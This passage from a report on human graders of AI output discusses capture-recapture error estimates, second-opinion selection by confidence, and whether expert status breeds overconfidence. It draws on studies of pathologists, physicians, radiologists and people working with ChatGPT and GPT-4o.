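The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things, for example if one checks the figures and the other the citations. Small numbers also make it unstable. If only four of the errors in the example had matched, the estimated total would have been 30. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, such methods tend to produce extreme overestimates and underestimates. In El Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, a version of the formula that corrects for small samples performed better, but it can't correct for errors that nobody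 can see.

### Choosing answers for a second grader

Organisations that can't afford two graders for every answer could give the second grader only the answers the first was unsure about. *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?* (Clayton, Eguchi and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence on how well this might work. In the study, 187 pathologists each diagnosed 48 skin biopsies and 115 each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies, rating their confidence in every diagnosis.

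The average AUC was 0.64 for skin and 0.66 for breast, a little lower than Ben's. Individual pathologists ranged from 0.37 to 0.87, and neither experience nor specialist training predicted who would do well.

The pathologists also said when they would want a second opinion. For those with an AUC of 0.8, the odds of wanting one on a skin biopsy were 4.6 times as high when their diagnosis was wrong as when it was right. For those with an AUC of 0.5, the odds were only 1.2 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of this link is inevitable, since a doubtful pathologist will probably both report low confidence and want help. Still, some of these pathologists could choose their own cases for review fairly well and others couldn't, and you couldn't tell the two groups apart from their CVs.

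Doubt is also useful only if people act on it. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed skin conditions from photographs and chose what to do next. Residents' confidence distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones about as well as qualified dermatologists' confidence did (the difference was not significant). But residents' confidence was much more weakly correlated with whether they chose to act (0.24, against 0.53 for qualified dermatologists). Across all participants, 12.1% of responses to the melanoma photographs were cases where the participant gave a wrong diagnosis and chose to do nothing.

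If an organisation had a second grader check the 40 verdicts Ben was least confident in, that grader would see 14 of his 20 mistakes, compared with about eight in a random 40. The other six are among the verdicts he gave with 90% confidence, so the second grader would not see them.

A 2016 simulation study of breast pathology by Joann Elmore and colleagues also suggests that confident diagnoses need checking. According to a summary by Cutler and Kolter, second opinions improved accuracy however confident the first pathologist was, and misclassification fell from 24.7% to 18%. But *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* notes that there are too many skin biopsies to review them all, and that nobody knows the best way to choose among them.

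A reasonable compromise is to send a second grader all the answers the first grader was unsure about, along with a random sample of those the first grader was confident about. The sample would also show how often confident passes are wrong, at least for errors the second grader can recognise.

### Feedback on confidence

Calibration is easier to improve than resolution. If a grader says they are 95% sure but is right 80% of the time, the organisation can tell them so or adjust their ratings afterwards, as Epping and colleagues did with people's estimates for blood cells. But no adjustment will help if a grader gives hits and misses the same rating, as Ann does.

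General feedback about people's thinking may not be enough to improve resolution. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 users of AI assistants, included a group that received such feedback. On the final test, that group's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than other groups' did. However, the test had only six questions, and the researchers had to exclude 64 of the group's 144 members from this analysis because they had got everything right or everything wrong. The analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit.

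In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, combining payment with immediate feedback raised accuracy on puzzles with the AI from 49.6% to 63.3%. Confidence didn't reliably change, so the drop in overconfidence came from participants solving more puzzles.

An organisation that gives graders feedback on planted errors can check whether their resolution is improving by comparing their confidence on the errors they miss with their confidence on the errors they catch. If both fall by the same amount, the graders have become more cautious but no better at sensing where their mistakes are.

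## Whether expert status breeds overconfidence in checking

An organisation that hires specialists to check AI output may worry that the specialists trust their own judgement too much. This worry could mean three things. Experts may be more confident than novices, which does no harm if they are also right more often. They may be more overconfident, meaning that their confidence exceeds their accuracy by more than novices' does. Or feeling like an expert may make people check less carefully, regardless of how much they know.

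To compare overconfidence in experts and novices, researchers have to score their answers as well as ask how sure they are, since asking alone measures only confidence. To show that feeling expert harms checking, they need an experiment that changes how expert people feel without changing what they know, then counts the errors people catch and the correct answers they flag as wrong.

### Claiming to know invented terms

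*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) tested whether people who feel knowledgeable claim to know things that don't exist. In one experiment, 100 participants rated their knowledge of personal finance and of 15 finance terms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. The researchers had made up three of the terms, including "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they really knew.

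To test whether these people were just trying to look clever, the researchers ran another experiment in which they warned some participants that the list contained fakes. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) reports that the warning made people warier in general, but those who felt knowledgeable still claimed to know more of the fakes than others did.

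The last experiment changed people's sense of their own expertise. Participants were randomly assigned an easy quiz about famous US cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography, and were then more likely to say they knew of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. A quiz on famous cities can't have taught them much, so the feeling of expertise probably caused the extra false claims.

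A grader could make a similar mistake by passing an invented citation because it seems familiar. But participants only rated how familiar they were with each term, so the experiments don't show whether they would have looked a term up before relying on it.

Fradera's title is also too strong, because most of the evidence concerns people who rated themselves highly, not people with proven expertise. Actual knowledge seems to have the opposite effect. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) pooled 17 of their own studies in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* and found that people who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms in it. They found the same when they compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. The protection was modest, and it was greatest among people who saw themselves as experts.

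The people most at risk are therefore those who feel expert but lack the knowledge. A specialist grading just outside their own field, such as a cardiologist checking an answer about kidney disease, could easily be in this position.

### How sure experts are when they are wrong

*Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review, found that the answer depends on who counts as an expert. People who qualified through experience or a job title typically overestimated how often they were right. Results were mixed for people who had shown their knowledge on a test. Experts tended to underrate themselves relative to their peers, though few studies had looked at this.

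*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The non-experts were more overconfident overall, but experts were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts were in theirs. Experts' resolution, meaning how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was also about as low as non-experts'.

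These findings are compatible. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and averages 88% confidence when right and 76% when wrong. Their overall confidence is about 86%, which is 6 points too high. A novice who is right half the time and averages 74% confidence when right and 70% when wrong is 22 points too high. The expert is much less overconfident overall, but more confident when wrong. An organisation that asks for second opinions only when confidence falls below 75% would recheck the novice's mistakes but not the expert's.

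Experts can be very well calibrated if they get fast, clear feedback. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that American weather forecasters, who learn the outcome of each forecast within a day or so, gave reliable probabilities. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts (2005) found persistent overconfidence. Political predictions can take years to resolve, and people can dispute the outcome. Graders are usually closer to the political experts, because they seldom hear about the errors they missed.

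Feedback doesn't always help, though. Rutgers University's *Expertise as a Liability?* describes research in which experts tended to become more overconfident after being told their predictions were wrong. When experts first wrote a short paragraph about their values, this tendency weakened and they learned from the feedback. An organisation that tells specialists which planted errors they missed may therefore need to present that feedback as a normal part of the job.

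### Physicians on easy and hard cases

A 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues found that confidence can fall only slightly when a task gets harder. They asked 118 general internists in the United States to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received the information in stages, starting with the patient's history and ending with a definitive test. At each stage, they gave up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

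The physicians got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If we read those ratings as percentages, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. This conversion is rough, because someone who chooses 6 out of 10 may not mean a 60% chance of being right.

Selecting hard cases also makes people look more overconfident than they are in general. A physician who is perfectly calibrated across a year's patients will seem overconfident on cases that researchers chose because most physicians get them wrong. But most graders also miss plausible errors, so they may be similarly overconfident about them. The study included no novices, so it can't show whether expertise increased or reduced overconfidence.

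Meyer and colleagues also asked the physicians what extra help they would want before seeing the definitive test, and more confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. Physicians asked for more reference material on harder cases, but CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, an article from a medical malpractice insurer, reports that they mostly didn't ask for more tests or consultations on those cases. The link between confidence and tests doesn't prove that overconfidence did harm, since a physician with the right diagnosis also needs fewer tests, but hardly any physicians diagnosed the harder cases correctly.

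### Whether feeling expert closes the mind

In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (2015), Ottati, Price and colleagues proposed that people who feel they are experts become more closed-minded because society allows experts to be dogmatic. They reported support for this "earned dogmatism effect" in six experiments. In one, described in Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a difficult general knowledge test. With about 25 people in each group, the size of any effect is very uncertain.

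Robert Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated experiments from the paper and found the effect with only some of the methods for making people feel expert. It is therefore hard to predict whether a job title or a long career would have the same effect on a grader.

Being closed-minded is also different from checking badly, though the two may be connected. Dolan (2020) reports in *New psychology study provides insight into fundamental cognitive processes linked to dogmatism* that dogmatic people tended to make less accurate judgements because they were reluctant to look for more information. A grader who did the same would miss errors that another source could have exposed. But the research compared people who were already more or less dogmatic, so it doesn't show that feeling expert makes anyone search less.

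### Overconfidence when people work with AI

People can also be overconfident because they trust the AI too much. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 non-experts to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem.

| | Problems right, of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| People in an earlier study, without AI | 9.5 |
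| Participants with ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score with ChatGPT | 16.5 |
| Participants' estimate of ChatGPT's score alone | 17.7 |

Participants overestimated their own score by 3.5 points and ChatGPT's by about 4, though the ChatGPT average is slightly unreliable because a few participants must have entered impossible numbers. They thought they would have solved only 11.6 problems without ChatGPT, so much of their overconfidence seems to have come from overrating it.

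Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, though the correlation was small (0.21, or about 4% of the variation). Those who rated themselves as better at using AI, or at appraising it critically, were more confident but no more accurate. These were self-ratings, so the result resembles the one for invented finance terms. It also fits the weak evidence that an AI label influenced technologically confident teachers. Fernandes and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a second study of 452 people, whom they paid to assess themselves accurately.

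In other experiments, people trusted their own information too much and rejected correct output. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), lay people recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could look things up. For each correct verdict, they earned 35 cents and a better chance of winning $20. They learned the right answer after each statement.

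In the first stage of the experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. This overconfidence was worst among participants who said they hadn't used outside sources. In the second stage, participants judging alone were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% for those who saw the AI's estimate. Participants would have been right about 73.3% of the time if they had simply followed the AI.

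When the AI was very sure, people would have done better to follow it than to use their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to what they knew or found themselves. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. Some people therefore overruled a confident AI after very little checking.

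Unlike that experiment, a related one with over 225 radiologists shows how experts behave. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring explains that these radiologists also gave too little weight to an AI's reading of X-rays. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet seeing its assessments didn't improve their accuracy on average. They judged the reliability of their own readings about right but underrated the AI's, so overconfidence wasn't the main cause. Moehring thinks years of practice had taught them how far to trust themselves.

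This is the most direct evidence here on experts, and it goes against the idea that expert status makes people overrate their own judgement. So when experts reject correct advice, as the endoscopists often did, overconfidence may not be the reason. They may judge their own ability accurately but misjudge the AI's. However, the radiologists were judging probabilities for familiar kinds of images, so their good self-knowledge may not carry over to a long AI-written report.

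When AI systems give full written answers, people may accept them too readily. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI systems, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses that people saw. People overruled the AI more often when they were highly confident, but even then they kept their own answer only 38.1% of the time. Deferring was usually sensible, because people working alone got only slightly more than a third of the questions right.

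### From self-belief to missed errors

Overconfidence can lead the same grader to reject right answers and pass wrong ones. Suppose a specialist checks 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and judges both right and wrong answers correctly 70% of the time. She will flag 70 wrong answers and 270 right ones, so only 21% of her flags will be justified. If she knows how common errors are and how accurate she is, she will treat a flag as a reason for a second look. If she instead thinks she is right 95% of the time, she will believe 68% of her flags are justified and may reject the answers outright.

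She will also pass 660 answers, of which 30 are wrong. If she knew her true accuracy, she would expect about 30 errors and might ask a colleague to recheck the answers. If she believes she is 95% accurate, she will expect only about four and probably won't bother. Her one clue that something is wrong is that she has flagged 340 answers, when a grader who was 95% accurate would have flagged about 140.

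A grader's view of her own speed also affects how long she looks. In the search-time model used earlier, suppose she plans to stop once she has found 90% of the errors she can find. If the model's pace, τ, is 10 minutes, this takes 23 minutes. If she thinks she works twice as fast as she does, she will stop after about 12 minutes and find only 68% of them. If she instead overestimates the range of errors she can recognise, she may search for longer, because she thinks she can find more, but she will see less reason to ask someone with different knowledge.

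Some evidence supports parts of this explanation. Confident physicians asked for fewer tests, and pathologists whose confidence tracked their accuracy were better at choosing which diagnoses needed a second opinion. But these are correlations, and none of the studies cited here measured whether expert graders of AI work check less, or ask for less help, because they overrate their skill.

To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign specialists an easy or a hard qualifying quiz, then have them grade a mix of correct AI answers and answers with planted errors. They would record how long each specialist spent, how often they asked for a second opinion, and their hits and false alarms. They would also have to check that the quiz had changed how expert the specialists felt. A few easy questions might make someone who rarely thinks about geography feel more expert, but they may have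 little effect on a surgeon with 20 years of experience.
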